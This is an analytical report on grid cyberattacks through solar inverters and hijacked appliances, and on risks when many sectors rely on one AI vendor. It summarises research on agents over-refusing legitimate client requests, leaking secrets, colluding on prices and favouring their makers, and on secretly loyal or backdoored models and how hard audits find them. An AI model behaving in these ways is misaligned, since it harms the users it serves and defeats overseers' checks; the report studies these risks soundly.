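| Tampering through the interfaces that other software uses | 3 | 3 | 4 | 36, high |
| A backdoor in the inverter, deliberate or not | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18, medium |
| Destroying or taking over the physical servers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 27, high |
| Stolen access of an installer or other third party | 2 | 4 | 4 | 32, high |
| Stolen access of the maker | 4 | 3 | 3 | 36, high |
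| Malicious firmware, without the maker's help | 5 | 2 | 3 | 30, high |
| Malicious firmware, with the maker's help | 5 | 5 | 1 | 25, high |
| Direct commands, with the maker's help | 5 | 5 | 1 | 25, high |

The last two ratings depend almost entirely on a political judgment. Chinese companies supply most of Europe's inverter capacity, and DNV considers a large attack "trivial" if one of the big ones cooperates. DNV gives these routes the lowest likelihood score because nothing like them has happened and because such an attack could count as a declaration of war. A likelihood of 2, which DNV gives other events without a known precedent, would double the risk score to 50 and make it critical. DNV expects EU rules to lower most of the other high ratings to medium, but not these two.

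The likelihood scores for the other routes are based on attacks on all kinds of critical infrastructure, because few have targeted solar. DNV lists four incidents in the solar industry up to October 2024, none of which caused a blackout. In 2019, an attack on a firewall left operators unable to monitor 500 megawatts (MW) of renewable plants. In Romania, solar customers used an installer's login to switch off a voltage function so that they could sell more electricity. Criminals hijacked about 800 solar monitors and used them to hide bank thefts, and a pro-Russian group published stolen passwords for 22 sites in Lithuania.

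Some of DNV's impact scores may be too low. Researchers at the security company Bitdefender found flaws that let them take over any account on Solarman, a third-party cloud service for managing solar systems. Solarman has access to roughly 200 GW of capacity, though DNV doesn't say how much of it is in Europe. If a flaw like this could suddenly remove more than 10 GW there, its score would be 5 × 3 × 4 = 60 instead of 36.

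### How much capacity the makers can reach

No public register shows how many inverters of each brand are running. DNV therefore used data on shipments to Europe from 2015 to 2023, which total about 350 GW, and assumed that each maker can reach 70% of its devices. The next table applies that share to the figures in the study's chart. The last column uses 90%, because DNV estimates that more than 90% of small systems are online.

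| Maker | Shipped (GW) | Reachable at 70% (GW) | Reachable at 90% (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 114 | 79.8 | 102.6 |
| Sungrow | 54 | 37.8 | 48.6 |
| SMA | 30 | 21.0 | 27.0 |
| SolarEdge | 25 | 17.5 | 22.5 |
| GoodWe | 17 | 11.9 | 15.3 |
| Fronius | 17 | 11.9 | 15.3 |
| Growatt | 13 | 9.1 | 11.7 |
| SofarSolar | 11 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| Ginlong | 10 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Fimer | 10 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| Power Electronics | 9 | 6.3 | 8.1 |
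| Ingeteam | 8 | 5.6 | 7.2 |
| AISWEI | 6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |

If makers can reach 70% of the capacity they shipped, the chart's figures put six of them above 10 GW and twelve above 5 GW. The study's text gives seven and thirteen. Rounding in the chart can't explain the difference, since Growatt would have had to ship more than 14 GW to pass 10 GW. At 90%, the chart's figures give exactly seven and thirteen, so DNV may have used a higher share than the 70% it states.

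The error changes little, but the 70% figure is poorly supported. DNV introduces it as an assumption about small systems and then applies it to every maker's whole fleet, including solar parks, where makers usually have no direct access. Shipments also don't match what is in use. Europe had about 337 GW of solar in 2024, including systems older than the shipment data, so some of the 350 GW of inverters shipped were presumably still in warehouses or had replaced older ones.

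These qualifications got lost when others quoted the study. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, a lobby group for European manufacturers, claimed that Huawei and Sungrow "already control remote access to 168 GW" (ESMC (2025)). That is everything the two companies shipped. At DNV's own 70%, the figure is about 118 GW:

(114 + 54) × 0.7 ≈ 118

Counting only the two companies' rooftop inverters lowers the figure to about 76 GW, assuming they sell the same mix of small and large systems as the rest of the market.

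Even the lowest of these numbers is about 25 times the 3 GW that DNV treats as dangerous. But these are capacities, and the power a shutdown command would remove depends on how much the panels are producing. At night, it would remove no solar power. When panels produce half their maximum, removing 3 GW from the grid would require switching off 6 GW of capacity, or 7.5% of what Huawei could reach at 70%.

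### Would losing 3 GW endanger the grid?

DNV warns in its study that an attacker who took over 3 GW of well-chosen solar capacity could seriously affect the European grid. It chose this threshold because the grid has to keep 3 GW in reserve for sudden losses. Its other threshold, 10 GW, is an estimate of the loss that would most likely start a cascade of outages, and DNV says a more precise figure would need further research. The detailed simulation results are in an appendix that isn't public, so outsiders can't check them.

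A simple formula gives a sense of the scale. Europe's grid runs at 50 Hz, which reflects the speed at which its big generators turn together. When some generation suddenly disappears, the remaining generators make up the difference from the energy of their own rotation, and so they slow down. The initial rate is:

rate of frequency change = (lost power × 50 Hz) / (2 × inertia constant × system capacity)

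The inertia constant is the number of seconds for which the spinning generators could supply their full output from stored motion alone. If 3 GW disappears from a system of 300 GW with an inertia constant of 5 seconds, the result is:

(3 × 50) / (2 × 5 × 300) = 0.05 Hz per second

At that rate, the frequency would take 20 seconds to fall by 1 Hz if nothing responded, but the automatic controls on generators start to respond within seconds. In an isolated grid of 30 GW, the same loss would lower the frequency ten times as fast.

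An event in 2023 supports this estimate. Two French nuclear plants disconnected at the same time, and the grid lost 2.66 GW. The frequency fell only to about 49.88 Hz, well above the level at which the grid starts to cut off customers automatically. If the drop grows in proportion to the loss, losing 3 GW would have lowered the frequency to about 49.86 Hz. DNV itself cites the French event to confirm that the European grid is "quite resilient" to sudden losses.

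A bigger attack could exhaust the reserve. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* (2026) cites an estimate that an attacker would need 2 to 3.5 times the reserve to move the frequency by 1 Hz, depending on electricity demand at the time. With a reserve of 3 GW, that is 6 to 10.5 GW, and the upper end is close to DNV's threshold for a cascade. A 3 GW loss would therefore probably use up the grid's margin without causing a collapse, leaving little to cover another large failure for a while.

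The dangers described so far involve frequency, but DNV describes rapid swings in voltage in more detail. Frequency is nearly the same everywhere on a connected grid, while voltage varies from place to place. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which is energy that moves back and forth between equipment and the grid in every cycle without doing net work. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and supplying it raises the voltage. An inverter can do either, and a remote command can switch it between the two.

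Suppose inverters that deliver 3 GW are each set to absorb about a fifth as much reactive power as the ordinary power they deliver. Together they absorb roughly 600 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr), the unit of reactive power. If they all switch to supplying the same amount, the reactive power on the grid changes by about 1,200 MVAr, although the panels deliver as much electricity as before. DNV warns that such a swing could trip the protective devices of larger power plants nearby. DNV can't say how far or how quickly the grid's own voltage controls would counter the swing, and nobody can test this at full scale.

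### How voltage blacked out Spain and Portugal

Something close to the second half of this scenario happened without an attacker. At 12:33 p.m. on April 28, 2025, the grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, and more than 50 million people lost power. An investigation by the Government of Spain (2025) found no evidence that a cyberattack was the cause, although it did find security weaknesses. The fullest explanation comes from a panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) calls it the first blackout of its kind in Europe, because excessive voltage caused it. The collapse went as follows:

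1. Between 12:03 and 12:22, the grid's frequency and power flows oscillated twice. Operators damped the oscillations by cutting exports and connecting more lines. This worked, but it left the lines lightly loaded, which raises the voltage.
2. From 12:32:00, large renewable plants in Spain reduced their output by about 500 MW. Their settings tied reactive power to output, so they also absorbed about 100 MVAr less, and the voltage rose further.
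3. At 12:32:57, high voltage tripped a transformer near Granada. The grid lost 355 MW of generation and, with it, 165 MVAr of absorption.
4. From 12:33:16, another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz, followed within about two seconds by 928 MW in several provinces.
5. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. By 12:33:24 their last link to France had gone, and the system collapsed.

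*The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025) explains why each disconnection led to more. A plant that disconnects because of high voltage stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises at neighboring plants, and their protective relays disconnect them too. As with the robotaxis that stopped in traffic, each unit's protective response made conditions worse for the others.

Spain's grid had little safety margin against high voltage. Its 400-kilovolt (kV) lines were allowed to reach 435 kV, but some generators could disconnect above that same level, and others disconnected earlier than the rules permitted. Operators could have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but only about 58% of that capacity was connected at 12:32. They had to switch on the rest by hand, which was too slow for the last 38 seconds.

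Automatic load shedding cut off customers as designed, but this didn't help. It is meant to correct a shortage of generation, and cutting off customers tends to raise the voltage. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that, according to the panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step even with more inertia. The formula for frequency is therefore almost useless for predicting a failure like this one.

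Rooftop solar systems also contributed. In the minute before the first big disconnection, demand on Spain's local networks seemed to rise by about 317 MW, partly because small solar systems had switched themselves off. According to pv magazine, the companies that run these networks had no production data for units below 1 MW, and the investigators relied on totals that two inverter makers supplied voluntarily.

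#### What the blackout implies about an attack

Some politicians directly linked the blackout to Chinese inverters. In a question to the European Commission, the Dutch member of the European Parliament Bart Groothuis pointed out that six Chinese vendors control more than 219 GW and that Spain's grid collapsed after losing 2.2 GW. He concluded that the vendors "could remotely shut down Europe's grid" (Groothuis (2025), in *Toolbox to restrict risky photovoltaic (PV) inverters from European electricity grid*).

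The 219 GW is again the total shipped, and 70% of that would be about 153 GW. The comparison with Spain is a more serious mistake. France lost more generation in 2023 than the 2.2 GW in his question, but its customers stayed connected. In Spain, the lost generation was part of a voltage cascade that was already under way. The outcomes differed because the grids were in different states, so dividing a vendor's capacity by 2.2 GW doesn't show how many blackouts it could cause.

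The blackout does support a more limited fear, that an attacker could try to create similar conditions on a day when voltages were already high. Reactive power, the speed of changes in output and the voltage at which devices disconnect all contributed to the blackout, and an inverter's maker can change all three remotely. How many inverters such an attack would take, and where, is unknown outside DNV's confidential appendix.

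This kind of access could also make the grid safer. The panel recommends that small solar systems stay connected through short periods of high voltage, and manufacturers could send new settings to existing inverters where the hardware allows it. Albustami and Taha propose a warning tool for operators that calculates whether the next disconnection or switching operation would push the voltage at any protective relay past its limit before the controls can respond. In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Spanish mechanism, it flagged every event that set off further disconnections within the time the relays take to act. Its results are firm only where operators know the relay settings, which they often don't for rooftop systems.

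### Hijacked air conditioners and water heaters

An attacker can also upset the grid by changing how much electricity people use. *BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) simulated an attacker taking over many high-power appliances and switching them on at the same time, counting an air conditioner as 1 kW and an electric water heater as 5 kW. The attacker doesn't need access to a power company and can try again if an attempt fails.

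Their two best-known results come from different models:

- In a small standard model with nine nodes, a 30% rise in demand disconnected every generator. This took 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters.
- In a model of the Polish grid at its summer peak in 2008, a rise of only 1%, or about 210,000 air conditioners, led to 263 line failures and cut off 86% of demand.

The small model is named after the council that coordinated the grid in the western United States, which makes the first result sound more alarming than it is. Ninety thousand air conditioners use 90 MW. If that is 30% of demand, total demand in the model is about 300 MW, far less than in the western United States.

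The Polish result is harder to dismiss, and it became the center of the dispute. Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019), in *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, replied that Soltan and colleagues had left out much of the equipment that protects a grid. In the earlier model, a line failed as soon as it carried more than its rated load. Huang and colleagues gave each line a relay that waits, and waits longer when the overload is smaller:

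waiting time = 0.05 × 0.14 / ((current / threshold)^0.02 − 1) seconds

They set the threshold at twice the line's limit, so a line at 1.9 times its limit never disconnects, while one at 2.2 times disconnects after about 3.7 seconds.

They also added load shedding. In the nine-node model, a 15% rise in demand disconnected all the generators without intervention. With load shedding, the grid cut off 5% of demand when the frequency fell from the North American standard of 60 Hz to 59.3 Hz, and a total of 15% at 58.9 Hz. The frequency then recovered and no generator disconnected. Some customers would have lost power, but engineers wouldn't have had to restart the whole system, which can take days.

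Huang and colleagues then used a model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes. A 1% rise in demand was 822.7 MW, the load of about 822,000 air conditioners, and lowered the frequency only to 59.875 Hz. Attacks with more than 8 million air conditioners could split the grid into separate islands or force it to cut off some customers, but they found that causing a blackout of the whole system would still be very difficult.

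The reply also has weak points. Its high threshold for line failures makes the grid look more resilient, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that an overloaded line sags and may fail by touching a tree. They used a different grid from the Polish one, so they didn't show that Poland's would have survived. They also spread the hijacked appliances evenly across the grid, reasoning that an attacker who breaks into one brand gets its devices wherever people have bought them.

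*MaDIoT 2.0*, a 2022 study, challenged that last assumption. Its attacker knows the state of the grid and uses a measure of instability to choose when and where to switch appliances on. This takes more knowledge than the original attack, but not necessarily more devices. Someone who controls all of a brand's devices through the vendor's cloud could also command only those in one region, if the vendor records where they are.

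#### Work since 2025

More recent studies have moved from air conditioners to car chargers, heat pumps and home batteries. *The Dark Side of Flexibility* (2025) sorts attacks into static (which create a lasting imbalance), switching, periodic and combined. It includes devices that can both draw power and feed it back. An attacker can shift the balance further with each of these, since a 5 kW home battery that changes from discharging to charging shifts it by 10 kW.

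An attacker can use fewer devices if the attack is well timed. If chargers are switched on and off in rhythm with the natural oscillation between two regions of a grid, each cycle can add to the last. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (2025) applied this work to a model of Great Britain's grid and tested how well large batteries that react quickly to changes in frequency limit the damage.

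An attacker may not have to forge a command. *Delay Attacks on the German Smart Metering Infrastructure* examines what happens when someone delays genuine signals, such as an instruction for heat pumps to use less power, so that devices obey them at the wrong time. The study found that this disturbs the grid more, and for longer, than blocking the signals. Signed commands would not prevent it unless the device also checked how old they were.

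Adding 3 GW of demand would take about 3 million air conditioners, 600,000 water heaters or 430,000 car chargers rated at 7 kW, and all of them would have to be off beforehand. Mirai, the network of hijacked devices behind the 2016 attack on Dyn, had about 600,000 devices, but they were mostly cameras and recorders, which use little power. Moving Europe's frequency by 1 Hz would take an estimated 6 to 10.5 GW, or roughly 860,000 to 1.5 million of the same chargers. The million chargers that started together by accident in the earlier example would be enough in some conditions.

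*Defending the power grid by segmenting the EV charging cyber infrastructure* (2026) points out that an attack on EV chargers can overload individual lines and transformers even when the country's reserve is larger than all the charging the attacker could manipulate. It proposes dividing the network that controls the chargers so that one break-in reaches fewer of them. Earlier simulations it cites found that this could reduce by up to 50% the number of customers' loads the grid has to cut in the worst case.

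## What follows if many sectors rely on one AI vendor

Dividing a charging network limits how many chargers one break-in can reach, but it protects much less if every part of the network takes its decisions from the same company's AI. Schneier's comparison with assistants or lawyers who all work for one agency describes this situation. It combines four risks with different causes:

- shared error, in which the same model makes the same mistake everywhere;
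- divided loyalty, in which one AI acts for both sides of a deal or favors its maker;
- hidden control, in which somebody alters a model so that it secretly serves them;
- leverage, in which the vendor withdraws the service, raises its price or changes it.

All four grow as the number of suppliers shrinks.

### How few companies supply AI

Two surveys of business customers show different leaders in the market for AI models. *Leaders, Gainers and Unexpected Winners in the Enterprise AI Arms Race*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, puts OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%. The 100 executives surveyed expected OpenAI to have 53% in 2026 and Anthropic and Google 18% each, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast*. In 2025, Menlo Ventures' *Change in Enterprise LLM API Market Share* put Anthropic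 first with 32% of business usage, ahead of OpenAI with 25% and Google with 20%.

One survey measures spending and the other measures usage. Each firm also found that a company it had invested in was the leader, OpenAI for a16z and Anthropic for Menlo. But three companies dominate in both surveys, with 89% of the market in the executives' forecast and 77% in Menlo's figures.

A standard formula converts market shares into an effective number of suppliers:

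effective number = 1 / (sum of the squared shares)

Ten equal suppliers give 10. The executives' forecast gives about 2.8, and Menlo's shares give between 4.3 and 4.7, depending on how the smaller companies split the remaining share.

Cloud hosting is similarly concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received 61% of business spending on it in the third quarter of 2023 and 63% two years later, according to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025). CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026*, which also uses Synergy's data, reports 67%. That is a big jump after two years of slow growth. Google's gain over the year only offset Amazon's loss, so either Microsoft's share grew a lot or Synergy changed what it counts.

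Customers of a vendor with a large market share may still have alternatives. a16z also cites a panel of about 1,000 companies in which around 85% used OpenAI and nearly 55% used Anthropic, so at least about 40% must have used both.

None of these figures is a count of devices, and nothing published shows one AI model controlling devices across several sectors at scale. Google's Gemini controls lights and thermostats in many homes. Waymo has the same parent company as Google, but its cars use their own driving software. Solar inverters follow fixed rules. For now, the agency comparison fits office work better than machinery.

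### Why counting brands misleads

Suppose ten thermostat brands each have a tenth of the market. They look like ten independent suppliers, but eight of them send their customers' requests to the same AI model, and the other two use a different model each. The effective number of models is then:

1 / (0.8² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 1.5

A customer who replaces one of the eight with another gets a new box and the same decisions.

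Models sold under different brands can also be very similar. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared Google's text-unicorn with palmyra-x-v3, from the company Writer. Both were wrong on about 22% of the test questions, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. The match doesn't prove that they are the same model, but a buyer who chose both for variety would have gained almost nothing.

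Even a correct list of models can miss a shared dependency, since three different models on one company's servers can all fail in the same outage. The list can also go out of date without warning, as it did when the home system that Zhan and colleagues tested switched from one company's model to another's.

### Shared error

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied the farming term "monoculture" to computers. When every plant is alike, one disease can destroy the whole crop. Most personal computers ran Windows and so had the same flaws, which let worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread from one to the next. The seven authors included Schneier. A trade association that had warned about Microsoft's dominance during the company's antitrust case published the report, but the association said the authors had reached their conclusions independently.

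Geer and colleagues also explain that spare machines protect against a broken machine but not against a software flaw, because the spares run the same software. AWS's three copies of one program had the same limitation. Protecting against a shared flaw requires different software.

#### Harm without an attack or a breakdown

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves that, in a simple hiring market, a monoculture can make decisions worse even when nothing fails. Two firms each want to hire one person. Each can rank the candidates itself or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor that sells both firms the same one. The firms hire in random order, and the second hires the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

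The following figures are illustrative. Three candidates are worth 10, 1 and 0 to an employer. A ranking either has them in the right order or reverses them. The vendor's ranking is right 75% of the time, and each firm's own is right 60% of the time. If both firms buy from the vendor, they hire candidates worth a total of 11 when the ranking is right and 1 when it is wrong:

0.75 × 11 + 0.25 × 1 = 8.5

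If they rank independently, both are right 36% of the time, only one is right 48% of the time, and both are wrong 16% of the time:

0.36 × 11 + 0.48 × 10 + 0.16 × 1 = 8.92

The total is higher with the less accurate rankings because one firm often hires the good candidate that the other missed. But neither firm has a reason to drop the vendor alone, because the average value of its hire would fall from 4.25 to about 4.03.

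Sharing an algorithm isn't always harmful. If the vendor's ranking were right 80% of the time, the total would be 9, and sharing would give the better result. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how rankings go wrong, there is a level of accuracy at which better individual decisions make the total worse. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculated a limit on the losses in a related hiring market and concluded that monoculture did not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

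The effect also depends on competition for the same few things. It could arise when two charging companies use one model to pick sites from the same short list, but not with thermostats in separate houses, because one family's warm living room doesn't prevent another family from having one. A more accurate shared model makes fewer mistakes there, and the remaining danger is that the mistakes happen at the same time, as in a fleet outage.

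#### Does another vendor make different mistakes?

Kim and colleagues compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On a second set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

The random baseline makes the models look more alike than they are, because some wrong answers would seem plausible to anyone. The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that a second model fails when the first one does.

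After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than two models from different companies in the first set, and about 7 points more often in the second. More accurate models also made more similar errors, whoever built them. Switching to another leading vendor may therefore remove only a small part of the similarity in errors.

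Using several models can still help a lot. The researchers simulated companies that interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If all of them used one model, 75% of applicants would never get an interview. With 20 companies and a randomly chosen model at each, about 20% got none. If the companies had chosen entirely at random, the figure would have been 0.3%:

0.75²⁰ ≈ 0.003

Some of the difference between 20% and 0.3% is harmless, since good models should agree that an unqualified applicant is unqualified.

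*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a stronger resemblance in forecasts. Across 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly. If three forecasters are equally accurate, the variance of their averaged error, as a share of one forecaster's, is:

(1 + 2 × correlation) / 3

If the correlation between models' errors is 0.77, the average of three models' forecasts has 85% of the error variance of a single model's, so adding two more vendors removes only 15% of the variance. At a correlation of 0.2, which an earlier study found to be typical for people, averaging three forecasts would remove 53%. However, that study used different questions, and unforeseeable events push all forecasters' errors in the same direction, so the gap between models and people may be smaller than it looks.

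### Divided loyalty

Suppose a household's AI agent and the power company's agent run on the same model. The household's agent is meant to charge the car cheaply by seven in the morning, while the power company's agent is meant to avoid a peak in demand and make a profit.

The agency comparison is misleading here because a model receives only the text that its software gives it, whereas a lawyer who secretly worked for both sides would remember what each had said. The household's agent doesn't learn the power company's plans merely because the two share a model. It would learn them if an operator put both clients' information into the same call or memory, as with the robots in the simulated kitchen.

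*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) turns the duties of a human representative into events that software can check in a log. The agent must not accept terms worse than its client's limit, exceed its authority, reveal secrets or make false claims. It must also pursue other remedies if an institution stonewalls. A charging agent would breach confidentiality if it told the power company the most the family would pay.

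Agents do give away such secrets. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models in conversations where the other side probed and pressured them. Li works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills. Nine models usually followed their client's legitimate requests, but together they leaked secrets in 12% of the original conversations and 18% of a newer set. Three others leaked in only 3% of the original set and 1% of the newer one, but failed to carry out legitimate requests in 67% and 82%. Better instructions and extra training reduced one kind of failure but increased the other. A power company could exploit an agent's tendency to leak, whichever model the company itself used.

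#### One vendor on both sides

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a real market in which Claude agents represented both buyers and sellers. For a week in December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let the agents trade their belongings without supervision. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and people generally rated the deals as fair.

Anthropic also ran parallel markets in which some people had Claude Opus 4.5 and others had the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got an average of $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, at a median price of $12. The people with the weaker agent didn't notice. They rated the fairness of their deals at 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 was neutral, almost the same as the 4.05 from people with Opus.

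The participants were colleagues spending Anthropic's money, so the test provides little evidence of how a company's agent would treat a stranger. But it does suggest that a vendor could affect the outcome without revealing either side's secrets to the other. If the power company pays for the large model and the household uses the free one, the household may lose a little money on every charge.

One AI can also serve both sides openly. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (2026), a neutral model learned each side's interests in confidence and proposed a replacement deal that took effect only if both sides accepted it. Outcomes improved, but the model had no stake in the deal and made no money from what it learned. Those conditions may be hard to guarantee if the power company pays for the model.

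#### Favoring the maker or a paying partner

Models can also prefer the company that built them. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) asked models to pair good and bad words with their own names and their rivals' names. Claude Sonnet 4 favored Claude over GPT 97% of the time, and GPT-4o and Gemini showed similar preferences for themselves.

The preference disappeared when the researchers used GPT-4o without the usual text identifying it as ChatGPT. When they identified it as Gemini instead, it preferred Gemini. A product's developer could therefore weaken the bias by leaving out the model's name. Word matching differs greatly from choosing an electricity contract, but Lehr and colleagues found similar effects when models evaluated job candidates and AI technologies.

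A hidden instruction would be a simpler way to favor someone. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a platform that tells its shopping agent to favor certain sellers even when those sellers charge more. A human agent who did this would breach a duty of loyalty. According to *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026), conversational AI currently owes its users no such duty.

#### Rivals that charge the same high price

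Households could also pay more for electricity if competing power companies use similar AI agents to set prices. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The agents were not told to cooperate, but two that aimed for long-term profit settled on prices 22% above the competitive level.

| Competing sellers | Price above the competitive level |
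|---|---|
| Two alike, aiming for long-term profit | 22% |
| One aiming for long-term profit, one for immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One language model and one simpler learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three language models | 36% |
| Five language models | 3% |

Differences in goals, data or type of program made it harder to keep prices high, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead. Mixing vendors may not be enough to prevent collusion either. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) found that groups of sellers using models from different companies were not always less likely to collude.

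### Hidden control

For years, Volkswagen secretly programmed its diesel cars to get around emissions limits. The cars passed official tests because their software recognized the test conditions, so owners and regulators had little reason to look further. Schneier uses the case to warn about manufacturers as well as hackers.

Somebody could alter an AI model in a similar way. Kwon and colleagues, in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, define a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a particular actor's interests without disclosure. That actor could be a foreign government or an executive at the AI company. Some of these models would act only after a specific trigger, while others would judge when and how to help. In a fleet of inverters, the first kind could shut the devices down on a fixed date, and the second could quietly favor one electricity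 trader whenever it had the chance.

Researchers have already built simple examples that pass tests based only on a model's answers. Kwon and colleagues also report that a leading model in public use systematically consulted one person's views before answering some political questions. This is evidence of influence over answers, not of a plan to control devices.

In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that secret loyalties could help a small group seize power. A coup has always needed the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse, and AI systems could replace them. The same reasoning applies to a fleet of devices. Today, an executive who wants to cut off a district's heating has to persuade an engineer to send the command, but an AI system could replace that engineer.

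An altered model is harder to check than altered firmware. An inspector can search a program's code for the line that causes a shutdown, but a model consists of billions of numbers, and no single number shows whom the model serves. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measured how well an AI investigator can find hidden behaviors. The study used 56 models, each with one of 14 behaviors, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, and each trained not to admit it. The investigator questioned a model and then made ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation, and in 58% with the best additional tool. Tools that examined the models' internal workings did worse than the best methods of questioning.

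The investigator ran on a small model, so a stronger one might find more. But the investigator was given the information that every model contained something hidden, and it could be wrong nine times out of ten. A real inspector wouldn't know whether there was anything to find, and would have to investigate every false alarm.

### Leverage

A vendor doesn't need to hide anything to use its position. Suppose it would cost $50 per house to move 200,000 houses to another company's AI. The current vendor could demand almost $10 million more before leaving became the cheaper choice:

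200,000 × $50 = $10 million

Geer and colleagues describe how Microsoft made it hard for customers to leave. It connected its programs so closely that customers couldn't easily replace one of them, and it could change the connections at any time. People also needed Office because everybody else used it. When Microsoft dropped its web browser for Apple's Macintosh in 2003, users could switch to Apple's own browser.

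Device makers have used this kind of power too. Schneier recounts that Keurig's coffee makers contain a computer that can force owners to buy a particular brand of coffee, and that US copyright law discouraged competitors from getting around it. Google's plan to replace its older home assistant with Gemini affects far more devices. Owners may well prefer Gemini, but they won't be able to keep the old assistant on their own hardware.

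A new version of a model can also change an agent's behavior, even when the model's name and price stay much the same. Li and Shi found that one model in Alibaba's Qwen family usually followed its client's legitimate requests, while a newer one refused many of them. A company that built its charging service on the older model would need to retest the service after an upgrade, and might not get to choose when the upgrade happens.

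### What a second vendor changes

| Risk | What a second vendor can reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Shared error | Outages, and mistakes peculiar to one model | Mistakes common to leading models |
| Divided loyalty | Conflicts that arise because one company serves both sides | Leaks under pressure, and each model's preference for its own maker |
| Hidden control | The number of devices that one altered model commands | The difficulty of finding the alteration, now in two models |
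| Leverage | The vendor's power to dictate terms | The cost of switching, and any cloud host that both vendors use |

Vendor diversity helps most against a vendor's leverage over its customers, provided they can switch. A power company that has tested its software with two vendors' models can leave one within days, while a company that has only signed a second contract may need months. Divided loyalty is the problem that diversity helps least, because most of those failures come from how an agent behaves toward the other side rather than from how many companies sell agents.

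### The case for one large vendor

A second vendor may also be less secure. Schneier points out that Microsoft, Apple and Google can pay for big security teams that test software and quickly repair flaws. Makers of cheap routers and video recorders often can't, and owners can update some of their products only by replacing them. In one test of 30 home routers, a researcher broke into half. This is compatible with the 2003 warning about monoculture that Schneier signed, because a large vendor can make break-ins rarer and still make each one more damaging.

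Suppose, for illustration, that 200,000 houses could be run either by one large vendor or by two small vendors with 100,000 houses each. The large vendor has a 1% annual chance of losing control of all its houses, and each small vendor has a 5% annual chance of losing control of all its houses.

| | One large vendor | Two small vendors, independent |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of houses lost per year | 2,000 | 10,000 |
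| Chance of losing any houses | 1% | 9.75% |
| Chance of losing all the houses | 1% | 0.25% |

The small vendors lose five times as many houses on average, but are only a quarter as likely to lose all of them in the same year. For heating, a city might accept the higher average to reduce the chance of a winter night when every house goes cold. The same trade would not be worthwhile for bedroom lamps. The small vendors' advantage also depends on their break-ins being independent. If they share software, so that a break-in at one leads to a break-in at the other half the time, the chance of losing every house rises to 2.5%, and the large vendor is better on every line of the table.

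A single supplier is also easier to inspect, since a regulator can concentrate its experts on one model instead of spreading them over twenty. That helps only if the inspector is independent. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* points out that the US agencies able to check models for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which has enormous leverage over the companies that build the models. An administration that wanted a model to favor it would therefore also control the agencies checking for that bias.

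Competition can make products less safe when customers can't tell which ones are safer. People who bought the cameras and recorders used in the 2016 attack on Dyn compared prices and features, so makers had little to gain by spending more on security. Microsoft, Apple and Google do compete partly on security, and their customers include companies that can test it. Most households can't test an AI agent, so more competition among agents could favor the cheapest one.

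## What would make such a system trustworthy

Most households will rely on an AI agent they cannot test. Their reliance makes the agent trusted, but it is trustworthy only if it deserves that reliance. Schneier's *AI and Trust* (2023) calls many internet services "double agents" because they seem to work for their users while secretly working for the companies that own them.

In the same essay, Schneier distinguishes trust in a friend, which depends on the friend's character, from what he calls social trust. A passenger boards a plane without knowing the pilot because laws and security technology make airlines predictable. AI that talks like a friend encourages people to trust it as one, when only social trust would make sense. Like the passenger, a homeowner doesn't need to know a lock maker's engineers if technology and law limit what they can do with the lock.

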